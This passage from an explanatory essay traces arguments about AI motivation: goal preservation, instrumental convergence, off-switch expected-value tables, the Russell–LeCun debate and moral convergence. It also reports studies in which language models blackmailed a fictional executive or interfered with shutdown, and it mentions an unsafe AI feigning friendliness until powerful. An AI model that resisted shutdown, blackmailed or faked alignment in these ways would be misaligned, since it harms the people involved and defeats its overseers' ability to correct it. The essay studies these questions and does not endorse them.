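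A third example is the argument that people will starve or watch television because cheap computers can do nearly every job better than people can. The missing step is that the AI will decide to take the jobs. This gap is easier to fill than those in the other examples, because an employer who owns an obedient machine can supply the motive. Yudkowsky's only objection to these arguments was that each is incomplete without a further argument that the AI would decide to act that way.

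He also admitted that dividing a mind into capability and motive is itself slightly anthropomorphic, though useful. To avoid the division, he described an optimisation process as a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. In these terms, you can infer from a machine's power how small a target it can hit, but not which target it will be.

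### Rewriting the goals

People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He called this another example of the giant cheesecake fallacy. An AI with access to its code would be able to change its goals, but it would also need a reason to. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) uses a later version of this example, in which Gandhi is offered the pill.

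As with the alien who would have to choose to like soft skin, the AI can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it already has. A future in which it pursues different goals will usually look worse by that standard, so it keeps its current ones.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had answered a subtler version. People asked what would happen if an AI that was curious because curiosity serves Friendliness found curiosity more *interesting* than Friendliness. He thought the question made sense for a human but not for an AI. "Interesting" would have to mean either pulses of pleasure, like those a person feels while solving a puzzle, or a second standard of what is desirable, and someone would have to explain how that standard got into the machine.

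An AI might still change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky suggested a way to prevent this, based on chip design. To verify a chip with 155 million transistors, engineers guide a theorem-proving program through the intermediate steps, and a simple checker confirms the result. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI that could both invent a large design and check it this way might rewrite itself many times without damaging its goals. Yudkowsky offered this as one possibility and did not develop it in the chapter.

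The murder pill is a convincing answer to the claim that an AI *must* abandon its goals. It is less relevant to a language model in training, because the training procedure changes the model without its approval. An AI built with the wrong goal would also have the same reason to refuse a correction. Yudkowsky had noticed this problem by 2001, when he listed the preservation of current goals among the behaviours to avoid and wanted an AI that would treat its programmers' first attempt at its goals as open to improvement.

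### Means that serve almost any goal

That list concerns the main exception to the giant cheesecake fallacy. If some means is useful for nearly every goal, a forecaster who doesn't know a capable agent's goal can still predict that the agent will use it. The second line of the argument then holds for almost any goal, not just a wish for cheesecake. Yudkowsky called such means "convergent subgoals", and the idea is now known as instrumental convergence.

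His leading example was an agent's own effectiveness, but he did not think an agent would value its effectiveness or survival for their own sake. An agent with a typical goal has a reason to want the future to contain *something* effective that shares that goal. Another AI with an identical goal system, arriving from the star Aldebaran, would serve just as well. Staying in operation is just an easy way for the agent to make sure such a thing exists.

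Yudkowsky also described goals for which the reasoning fails. It works for goals that need constant attention, or that an agent can fulfil more fully by staying around. Once an agent has achieved a goal that nothing can undo, continuing to exist has no further value to it. An agent whose final goal is to shut itself down will not protect itself. In a footnote, he considered an AI that had completed its only goal, leaving every action with a desirability of exactly zero. He thought it would most likely stop, continue with a leftover instrumental goal it had failed to cancel, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit".

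He wrote that convergence is a fact about the range of goals and gives an instrumental goal no "magical powers" inside a particular AI. One of his examples was turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware, which would help with any goal that benefits from more computing. A Friendly AI would reject this plan because it would defeat the AI's final goal. An AI whose goals took no account of people might go ahead even if the gain was extremely small, since nothing in its goals would count against the plan.

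### Omohundro's chess robot

The researcher Steve Omohundro made the idea widely known. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper that March, an earlier speaker had just talked about military robots and joked that the audience might have preferred chess machines. Omohundro replied that a chess robot could be dangerous too, according to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

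Omohundro defined an intelligent system, however it was built, as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He then derived its drives in order, starting with self-improvement. Such a system gains by improving its own software because the improvement benefits it for the rest of its existence. A careless improvement could alter its goals for just as long, so the system will first study itself and write its goals down explicitly. The natural way to write them is as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability.

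Omohundro supported this step with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever becoming better off. Other people can exploit such preferences by offering a series of bets that the person will accept and is certain to lose. According to the theorem, an agent that cannot be exploited like this must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, but he expected that an AI able to inspect itself would look for all its weaknesses.

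The theorem requires preferences to be consistent but leaves their content open. An agent that wants above all to be switched off at noon can still have a utility function. The chess robot protects itself because of its goal and because it can't play chess without power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to these two parts. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

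Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that an AI will protect its utility function. One is that an agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, for instance one that rewards the agent for overwriting the function with zero. Another is that an agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use.

The third exception came from Carl Shulman and bears on the punch in the nose. An agent might add a real wish for revenge to its utility function, then show the new function to its rivals. They would leave it alone because they would know it would retaliate even if doing so harmed it. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an AI gains almost nothing by turning retaliation from a policy into an instinct, because it can work out the policy in a moment. He had considered only the time saved, but if others can inspect the AI, the deterrent effect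 may matter far more. A machine that did not evolve might therefore develop something like vengefulness in this way, though only among agents that can read one another's goals.

"Drive" is a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests hunger or fear. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charging station so that it can keep running, but nobody thinks it is afraid to die. A program can also pursue a goal without having a drive in Omohundro's sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions it searches. More computing power lets it search more positions, but its search will never include guarding the plug, because that is not a chess move.

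This is correct about Deep Blue, but Omohundro was describing a machine that chooses among actions in the world and knows that somebody could switch it off. In 2008 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would give a chess program such a wide range of actions. An AI agent that can read a company's email and send messages already has that range.

### "Indifference, Not Malice"

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had made Omohundro's argument central to its case. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the idea that AIs will spontaneously develop "primate-like resentment" of their low status. The more plausible danger, they wrote, is that humans need scarce resources to survive, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. If an AI harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes, people would probably die.

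The 2010 paper added that an unsafe AI might imitate a kind one until it became powerful, because being destroyed would stop it from working towards its goals. Yudkowsky had described the same deception in 2001, so the difference was mainly one of emphasis. The 2001 text mostly discusses motives that a machine would lack, while the 2010 paper gives resentment one sentence and then turns to what a machine without it might do. A reader could easily find the first text reassuring about machines that fight for survival and the second alarming, but the two are consistent, because Yudkowsky had only ever denied that a machine would value its survival for its own sake.

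### When an agent has reason to protect itself

In an invented example, a robot's only final goal is that a parcel should arrive. Arrival is worth 1 to the robot, failure is worth 0, and its own survival is worth nothing. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it will certainly succeed. It could disable the switch first, with a 2 per cent chance of breaking itself in the process.

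The expected value is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables the switch. It therefore disables the switch, although it has no wish to live. The other rows of the table change one fact at a time.

| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will deliver the parcel | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disables it |
| If switched off, a second robot takes over and succeeds 95% of the time | 0.995 | 0.98 | Leaves it |
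| The parcel has already arrived | 1.00 | 1.00 | Has no reason to do either |
| Its goal also counts tampering with the switch as a loss of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Leaves it |

The second row is the case of the AI from Aldebaran. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* has a similar example, in which a weaker AI gives way to a stronger one with the same goals. More generally, let p be the chance of being switched off, r the chance that the job gets done anyway, and c the chance that tampering breaks the robot. While the parcel is undelivered, the robot has reason to disable the switch only if

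p × (1 − r) > c.

With the figures above, it will leave the switch alone once the second robot's chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. But a robot that valued its own survival would resist however good its replacement was.

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would accept an off switch for another reason. A young AI is untested, so it should believe that its goals may contain a fault. Suppose the chance of a fault is 5 per cent, and the programmers will use the switch only if they find one. Suppose also that a sound AI is worth 1, a switched-off AI is worth 0, and a faulty AI left running is worth −10. Keeping the switch is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and disabling it is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, so an AI that wants what its programmers want will keep the switch.

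This idea is attractive because the AI would choose the safeguard for itself, but the calculation favors keeping the switch only if the AI has the right goals. The switch is meant for an AI with faulty goals, which may not regard the damage as damage and will then reach a different answer.

### The sceptics' case

Several prominent scientists have argued that the fear of AI takeover is itself anthropomorphic. The psychologist Steven Pinker did so in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker wrote that people confuse intelligence with motivation. He argued that humans combine reasoning with goals such as dominating rivals because both came from natural selection, which is competitive. In his view, a designed system could as easily think like the shmoos, cartoon creatures who ingeniously barbecue themselves to feed hungry humans.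 He compared fear of superintelligence to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

Neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued along the same lines in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that we associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our ancestors win status and mates. The two don't always go together in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans are mostly solitary. Zador and LeCun suggested that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. In their view, an AI doesn't need a survival instinct because it hasn't gone through natural selection, and its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

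Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about selfishness in 2001. The argument is a good answer to people who expect a robot to rebel out of ambition, but it doesn't apply to the parcel robot, which has neither ambition nor a survival instinct.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this reply in a public exchange that followed the article. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes his example, which uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and the rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best solution includes pressing the button, even though the agent has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct. He called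 this a simple mathematical observation.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond. In the version on Parlons Futur, LeCun recognised the argument and summed it up as "a robot can't fetch you coffee if it's dead". He answered that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards.

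Those answers match the last two rows of the table, and Russell's example matches the first row, where the machine can disable the threat reliably and without loss. Each man was right about the machine he described. They disagreed about which machine companies would build and how reliably designers could write a penalty that covered every harmful means. A later commentary, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, finds good points on both sides but also much confusion, and warns that the exchange may disorient newcomers.

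Pinker had considered a version of the danger without evil robots, in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make paper clips might use our bodies as material. He thought these stories refuted themselves because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. Testing is a serious answer, but it is weaker against a machine that has an instrumental reason to behave well during tests. Pinker also proposed not building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer, and Yudkowsky is unlikely to have disagreed.

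### How much convergence is there?

Omohundro based his list on the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers at the institute's successor, described these arguments as intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical, and tried to put them into mathematics. Their model universe consists of separate regions. An agent that doesn't care what happens in one region will usually still take resources from it to use elsewhere, unless taking them would use up more than it gains.

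Philosophers have since questioned how much such results show. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow imagined choosing an agent's desires at random and asked whether rationality alone would then bias its choices. He found that such agents tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their present desires, or that give them more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards the other goals usually listed, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that convergence at best weakly supports the prediction of a catastrophe.

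A simple case shows where the third bias comes from. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the agent ranks the four at random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, the chance rises to 99 in 100, but if it offers only one, the chance is one in two. Survival is useful here only because it keeps options open, so the size of the effect depends on how many options the situation offers.

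Gallow's result agrees fairly well with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, since his list also included goal preservation and he treated survival only as a means. It is less favourable to Omohundro's claim that the drives will appear in advanced AI of any design. However, random desires are a strange standard, because nobody builds an AI by choosing its goals at random. Most of the goals that companies want machines to pursue, such as making money or finishing long projects, are easier for an agent to pursue if it stays in operation.

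David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), criticised the leading attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. His broader objection is that showing power would help an agent reach its goal doesn't establish that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will do so until it has disempowered humanity. Similarly, most people would find more money useful but don't rob banks to get it.

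The complaint resembles the giant cheesecake fallacy, but a different step is missing. The forecaster has supplied a motive without showing that it is strong enough to outweigh everything else. In Yudkowsky's solar system example, that step is the claim that the AI would act on even a tiny gain because nothing in its goals weighs against it. This is correct for a pure maximiser of one quantity, but much less clear for an agent that has many goals or stops when a job is done well enough. People who build AI can influence which kind they get.

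### Tests with replacement and shutdown

Since 2025 researchers have been able to test this on language models. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), the source of the fictional case in which a model can blackmail Kyle over his affair to avoid a shutdown. In the main version, the model is an email agent for a company that plans to replace it and is abandoning the goal the model was told to pursue. The researchers ran the scenario many times and counted how often the model sent a blackmail message.

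Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a control version, where the company's plans agreed with the model's goal and nobody mentioned replacing it, the models went on with their ordinary work. The conflict and the threat therefore caused the behaviour. The control does not show how, because an agent reasoning from its goal and a model continuing a familiar story would both be harmless when nothing threatens them.

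Another version comes closer to separating the two. The researchers told the model that its replacement would pursue the same goal, so an agent that cares only about its task should step aside (second row of the table). The Gemini models blackmailed less often in this version, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the successor shared their goal. Other models often still blackmailed. Means-end reasoning from the stated goal doesn't easily explain their behavior, unless they doubted the assurance or thought the successor would do worse. It is easier to explain if they had learned from human writing that a character facing replacement fights back.

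The scenario could also lead the model to act out a story. The researchers acknowledged that they had placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that the model might take them as a cue. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. If the model were only acting out a story, it might be expected to blackmail more often in the runs it called a test. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, so something else about them could explain the difference.

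A second group of experiments used a less dramatic scenario. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple tasks and a notice that the computer would shut down before they had finished, then measured how often the models interfered with the shutdown. Under some instructions, some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs, and several sometimes interfered even after being told explicitly to allow the shutdown. The rate depended on how clearly the instruction was worded and how strongly it suggested that the model's own survival was at stake.

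The unfinished tasks make this look like Russell's coffee robot. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, gave a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test and concluded that the model treated finishing the tasks as its most important instruction. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, the model stopped interfering. One clear sentence should not have had that effect if the model had a strong drive to survive, but it would if the model protected itself only as a means to finishing its work, because the sentence changed what that work was.

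So the shutdown tests fit means-end reasoning fairly well, but a simple form of that reasoning cannot explain some of the behaviour in the blackmail tests. Training affects blackmail too. Kutasov and colleagues made it rarer by training on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs, which did not remove the model's ability to infer that a machine out of service gets nothing done. The training may have changed the character that the model imitates. Or it may have changed what the model values, in which case the model could reason from means to ends as before and reach a different answer.

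The two explanations can also both be true. Human writing often depicts people who protect themselves in order to finish something, and a model that imitates one of them will reproduce the reasoning as well as the act. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary the factors that determine whether survival helps complete the task, such as the replacement's capability, independently of the emotional tone of the emails. If resistance fell steadily as the replacement became more capable, and stopped once the task was complete, that would suggest the model was using survival as a means to finish the task. If resistance rose and fell with the emotional tone instead, the model would more likely be following a script.

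## The expectation that intelligence brings benevolence

A person who doesn't expect machines to resent us may still expect them to become kind. Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same, good, values. The best argument for it starts with the premise that some moral claims are simply true, for example that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If so, a better reasoner should be better at discovering such truths. People also act on these discoveries. Some have freed slaves or stopped eating meat after losing an argument, although nobody threatened them and they had to give something up.

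Applied to machines, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This view is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine will discover which ones.
3. Discovering what is right is enough to move any mind to do it.
4. Doing what is right includes treating humans well.

None of these premises depends on human instincts. On this view, an alien would be kind for the same reason it would agree that 7 is prime, so Yudkowsky's evolutionary reply to the fear of resentment does not apply here. He had once believed most of this argument.

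### Yudkowsky's first view

At 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* some web pages that offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life". It was to reach the Singularity, the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, as fast as possible. Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a later forum post, quotes him answering "Yes" when asked whether an AI with a blank-slate goal system could reason its way to any goals at all.

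Yudkowsky did not promise that those goals would suit us. In a September 1999 message, *Dreams of Transcendence*, he wanted "to serve the ultimate good" and only hoped that it would include endless growth for every human being (Yudkowsky, 1999). That December he wrote that nobody could know what smarter AIs would do, but that it was probably better than leaving human minds in charge until we blew ourselves up. He therefore hoped that the fourth premise was true, but was willing to go ahead without it.

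In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several autobiographical posts of September 2008, he reconstructed the reasoning of a younger self whom he called Eliezer1997. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it does, humans have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us. If it doesn't, every outcome has a value of zero. Let q be the chance that life has a meaning, and G the gain in that case from building a superintelligence. The expected gain is

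q × G + (1 − q) × 0 = qG,

which is positive even if q is tiny. The possibility that life is meaningless drops out of the decision.

Yudkowsky warned that he was relying on memory, but a text from the time supports his account. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value and then doing nothing. This possibility didn't worry him, because it cancelled out of the calculation.

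Eliezer1997 argued that people who feared a superintelligence would wipe out humanity were claiming either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right. If nothing is right, they had no grounds for objecting. He left out the possibility that it would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway.

In March 1999, Fabulich (1999) raised a closely related objection in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" are not the only options. A goal can have value only to the person who holds it. The calculation fails once this third case is included, as these invented figures show.

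| Case | Chance | Gain from building | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist and move any mind | 60% | +1 | +0.6 |
| Nothing matters to anybody | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| People have goals of their own, and the machine ignores them | 10% | −10 | −1.0 |

The total is −0.4, so building is a bad bet even though the hopeful case is the most likely. The result now depends on how likely each case is, which he could ignore in the original argument.

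Yudkowsky later thought he had treated "should" as a kind of essence that makes things happen, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had therefore assumed, without noticing, that whatever would compel every mind is the same as what humans mean by "right".

### A fallback morality

By Yudkowsky's own account, nobody argued him out of this expectation. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how his change of mind began in 2000 with a small worry that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He could answer from his premises that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support another one, which would be a problem if life did have a meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, probably had that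 preference, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret having helped.

So he started to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He had to work out how to put a morality into a machine without appealing to a mysterious rightness, and morality became less mysterious to him as he worked. He later thought that starting to work out the details was important and that his reasons for starting had hardly mattered.

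Yudkowsky retreated from this expectation slowly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that in 2001 he admitted a growing chance that things might go differently, but never said outright that he had been wrong. This fits a message from about January 2002, in which he still recommended his list of questions about the meaning of life and called it only "a bit obsolete". According to *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, a summary on LessWrong, he saw the mistake when he thought of an AI as an optimisation process, which can be powerful without aiming at anything good. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled finally telling himself to stop and say "I'm not ready."

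Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* while he was moving away from the expectation that intelligence brings benevolence, and the book keeps part of that expectation. He still thought that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do right even if all its programmers were mistaken. It would treat what they told it as evidence about Friendliness and would investigate how they had come to believe it.

Suppose every programmer believes fish feel no pain, so they tell the AI to ignore the welfare of fish. The AI then discovers that fish do feel pain. If it is built to ask why its programmers gave the instruction, it will see that they care about pain and were mistaken about fish, and it will correct the instruction. An AI whose final goal is to follow the instruction as written can make the same discovery and keep ignoring the welfare of fish. Yudkowsky's hope in 2001 concerned only the first AI,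 whereas moral convergence predicts that the second will also change its behavior.

The first machine gets its standard from the people it corrects. If they were wrong about the standard as well as about fish, the machine would need some other way to detect the error. One reader of the 2008 posts, who had once shared Yudkowsky's early view, pointed out that nobody can program a search for objective morality without specifying what would count as finding it.

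### Goodness through cooperation

Others expected good machines without relying on pure reason. In *Ethics for Machines*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2000) compared moral codes to languages. He held that humans are born ready to learn a code, and that codes evolve along with the societies that follow them. Many dealings between people have the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does best by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. A code that makes people act against their own interest and common sense can therefore help their society grow, and other societies will imitate it. Hall wrote that such codes "are smarter than the people are", because they have adapted to long-term effects that nobody understood.

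He thought that machines left alone for long enough would develop consciences by the same process, but that many societies of AIs would first destroy themselves by fighting. He did not want to wait, so he wanted people to build consciences into machines, and he called building superhuman sociopaths "a blatantly stupid thing to do". He was optimistic that machines as smart as we are would then see the point of morality and thank us for their consciences instead of trying to get round them. By the time of his book *Beyond AI*, he was more willing to link goodness directly to intelligence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's introduction to the book's chapter *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, his view is that humans have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will go on to a "hyperhuman morality".

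Peter Voss thought that even Josh Hall's earlier essay, "Ethics for Machines", gave intelligence too little credit. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he complained that the essay rejected the possibility of deriving a morality by reason and overlooked how much morality depends on high-level intelligence.

Mark Waser made a more general claim than Hall's. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), he proposed a foundation for ethics that is an "attractor" in the state space of intelligent behaviour, a condition that intelligent agents tend towards from many starting points. He also warned that intelligent machines threaten our existence unless we take precautions, and that we will have to teach them how to be nice to us and why. The two statements are compatible because an attractor draws in only what starts near enough to it. In a later paper,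 *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser treated whether to give an AI moral emotions that it cannot alter as a critical early design decision, so he too came to rely on the design.

Selfish agents can benefit from cooperating if they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, with a chance d after each meeting that they will meet again. Each gets 3 points from a meeting in which both cooperate. An agent that cheats gets 5 points once, then 1 point per meeting because the other retaliates. The expected total is 3/(1 − d) for cooperating throughout and 5 + d/(1 − d) for cheating, so cooperation is better whenever d is more than one half.

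If one agent is so powerful that retaliation hardly hurts it and still leaves it with 4 per meeting, cheating is worth 5 + 4d/(1 − d), which is more than cooperating for every possible d. A smarter agent calculates this better and so stops cooperating sooner. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined this route from intelligence to kindness and two others, in which an AI acquires a lasting benevolent disposition or comes to value human welfare for itself. They argued that none of the three is reliable unless somebody designs the AI accordingly.

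Hall could answer that a conscience is valuable because it keeps working even when cheating would be advantageous. But he also observed that people who tinker with their own moral codes first adjust them to suit their interests. A machine that can rewrite its code has far more opportunity to do this than a person does.

### An argument for every mind

Yudkowsky argued against his earlier view on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted on 26 June, disputes the third premise, that any mind that discovers moral truth will be motivated by it. Some people, such as the novelist John C. Wright, believed they had a moral principle that every AI must accept. Others hoped that an AI free from the instructions of flawed humans would become virtuous by itself. Yudkowsky placed his 1996 self in the second group. He thought this group had better motives than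 the first but had misunderstood what freedom would mean for a machine.

The argument goes as follows:

1. A mind is a physical system, so agreeing with an argument is a physical event in it.
2. Suppose that a mind agrees with some argument when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts.
3. Somebody could build a nearly identical mind containing a device that sets this output to −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky pictured the device as a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor.
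4. This second mind obeys all the laws of physics and does not agree.
5. Somebody could do the same for any other argument, so no argument convinces every possible mind.

The third step describes how to build the exception, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how many possible minds there are. Yudkowsky thought people resist this conclusion because they still imagine a ghost in the machine that can overrule the code, when the code is the AI. Removing every assumption from a mind would leave something like a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

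This argument is sound, but a defender of moral convergence can easily concede that the mind with the grey man would not be persuaded. Someone who says that a proof in arithmetic convinces everyone doesn't mean to include calculators or people who are asleep. A more relevant exception would be a mind that reasons superbly about everything and still doesn't care what is right.

### Correct heaps

Yudkowsky described a species of this kind in *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, posted on 10 August. The Pebblesorters care most about making correct heaps of pebbles, but they can't explain what makes a heap correct. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. A leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and centuries passed before everyone agreed that he was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher ended it by displaying a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

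A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, which the reader can see but the pebble-sorters cannot. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 pebbles are both incorrect, because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

When the Pebblesorters are about to build an AI, a few of them warn that it might make heaps of 8. Most find this absurd, because they think a mind the size of a planet would immediately see that 8 is incorrect. Their evidence seems good, since educated societies agree about heaps that their ancestors fought over, and their nearest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9. They conclude that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps", stop worrying and build the AI.

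The Pebblesorters are right that the AI will know which heaps are correct, but human mathematicians know this too and don't want to stack pebbles. The trend in the Pebblesorters' history is also real, but it exists because they already care about correctness and use their intelligence to pursue it. Similarly, the human moral progress that Hall relied on occurred in a species that mostly cared about other people to begin with.

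The Pebblesorters also expect that an AI Biko had programmed to make heaps of 91 would notice the mistake and rewrite its goal. The AI would refuse, just as Yudkowsky would refuse the murder pill, because it would judge the change by its present goal. Suppose it expects to make a million heaps of 91 if it keeps that goal, and none if it changes to heaps of 101. It knows that 91 is 7 × 13, but that doesn't affect the comparison between a million and zero.

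Unlike an argument, however, a pill changes what people want without giving them a reason. People who change their values after an argument don't usually first work out whether the change would serve their present desires. Someone who reads about slaughterhouses may just find that meat now seems wrong. Yudkowsky's side can reply that this reader always cared about cruelty and has learned a fact about it, like the AI that learned about fish. That is plausible for many moral changes, but hard to show for all of them. The reasoning about the pill also covers only changes that an agent gets to approve in advance, so an argument might still change an agent's values before the agent has considered whether to let it.

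### What this means for moral truth

These arguments do not refute moral realism. In the parable, which heaps are correct is a fact that holds whether or not anyone cares about it. The argument about the grey man applies to facts as much as to morals, as Yudkowsky himself illustrated with a barrel of balls.

Yudkowsky concluded only that objectivity, wherever it comes from, cannot rest on persuading every possible mind. He accepted that the lack of a universally convincing argument does not disprove moral truth, since it would also disprove truth about the contents of a barrel. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white one from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next ball is red as (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7 if it was sure that the barrel began with six balls of each colour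 and that nobody puts a ball back, because two of the remaining seven would then be red. No argument from the draws alone will bring every possible mind to the same number, but there is still a fact about what is in the barrel.

The doubtful premise is therefore the third, a strong form of what philosophers call moral internalism. Yudkowsky said that moral internalism is false in a list of his views that Econlib (2016) published. In his reply there, the economist Bryan Caplan, a moral realist, disagreed with him about much else but agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. A realist can consistently believe that cruelty is wrong and that a superintelligence might be cruel despite knowing this.

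Other realists would defend a narrower premise, that moral truth moves every *rational* mind. They say a mind that doesn't respond to moral reasons isn't fully rational, however well it calculates. The parable can't settle this, because it relies on a goal that looks arbitrary to us. A realist thinks pain differs from a composite heap because pain gives anyone a reason to prevent it, while the heap gives nobody a reason to do anything.

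*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) sets out some of the philosophy behind this reply. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who is an agent with a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical. Allan Gibbard answered with the example of a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible in the world and pursues it with complete consistency. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The man makes no factual mistake, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational. If a preference about one's own pain can be irrational, then perhaps a preference for paperclips over people can be too.

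Bostrom responds that Parfit's man could still be excellent at finding means to his ends, and therefore very intelligent, even if he lacks a sensitivity to reasons that a "fully rational agent" would have. This settles the practical question, because skill at finding means is what would make a superintelligence dangerous, whether or not we call it rational. To use the realist's reply as a forecast, someone would have to show that great skill at finding means tends to bring sensitivity to moral reasons with it. It might, if both draw on one general ability to weigh reasons. The 2008 posts show that a mind can have the skill without the sensitivity, but not how often this would happen in machines that people actually build.

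### Petersen's paperclip maker

Petersen tries to supply the missing connection between intelligence and benevolence without assuming that moral truths compel anyone. His example is a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. This goal leaves open whether staples count, or a paperclip that is 20 nanometres long, or one that would snap if anybody used it. Nobody could write down all the answers in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

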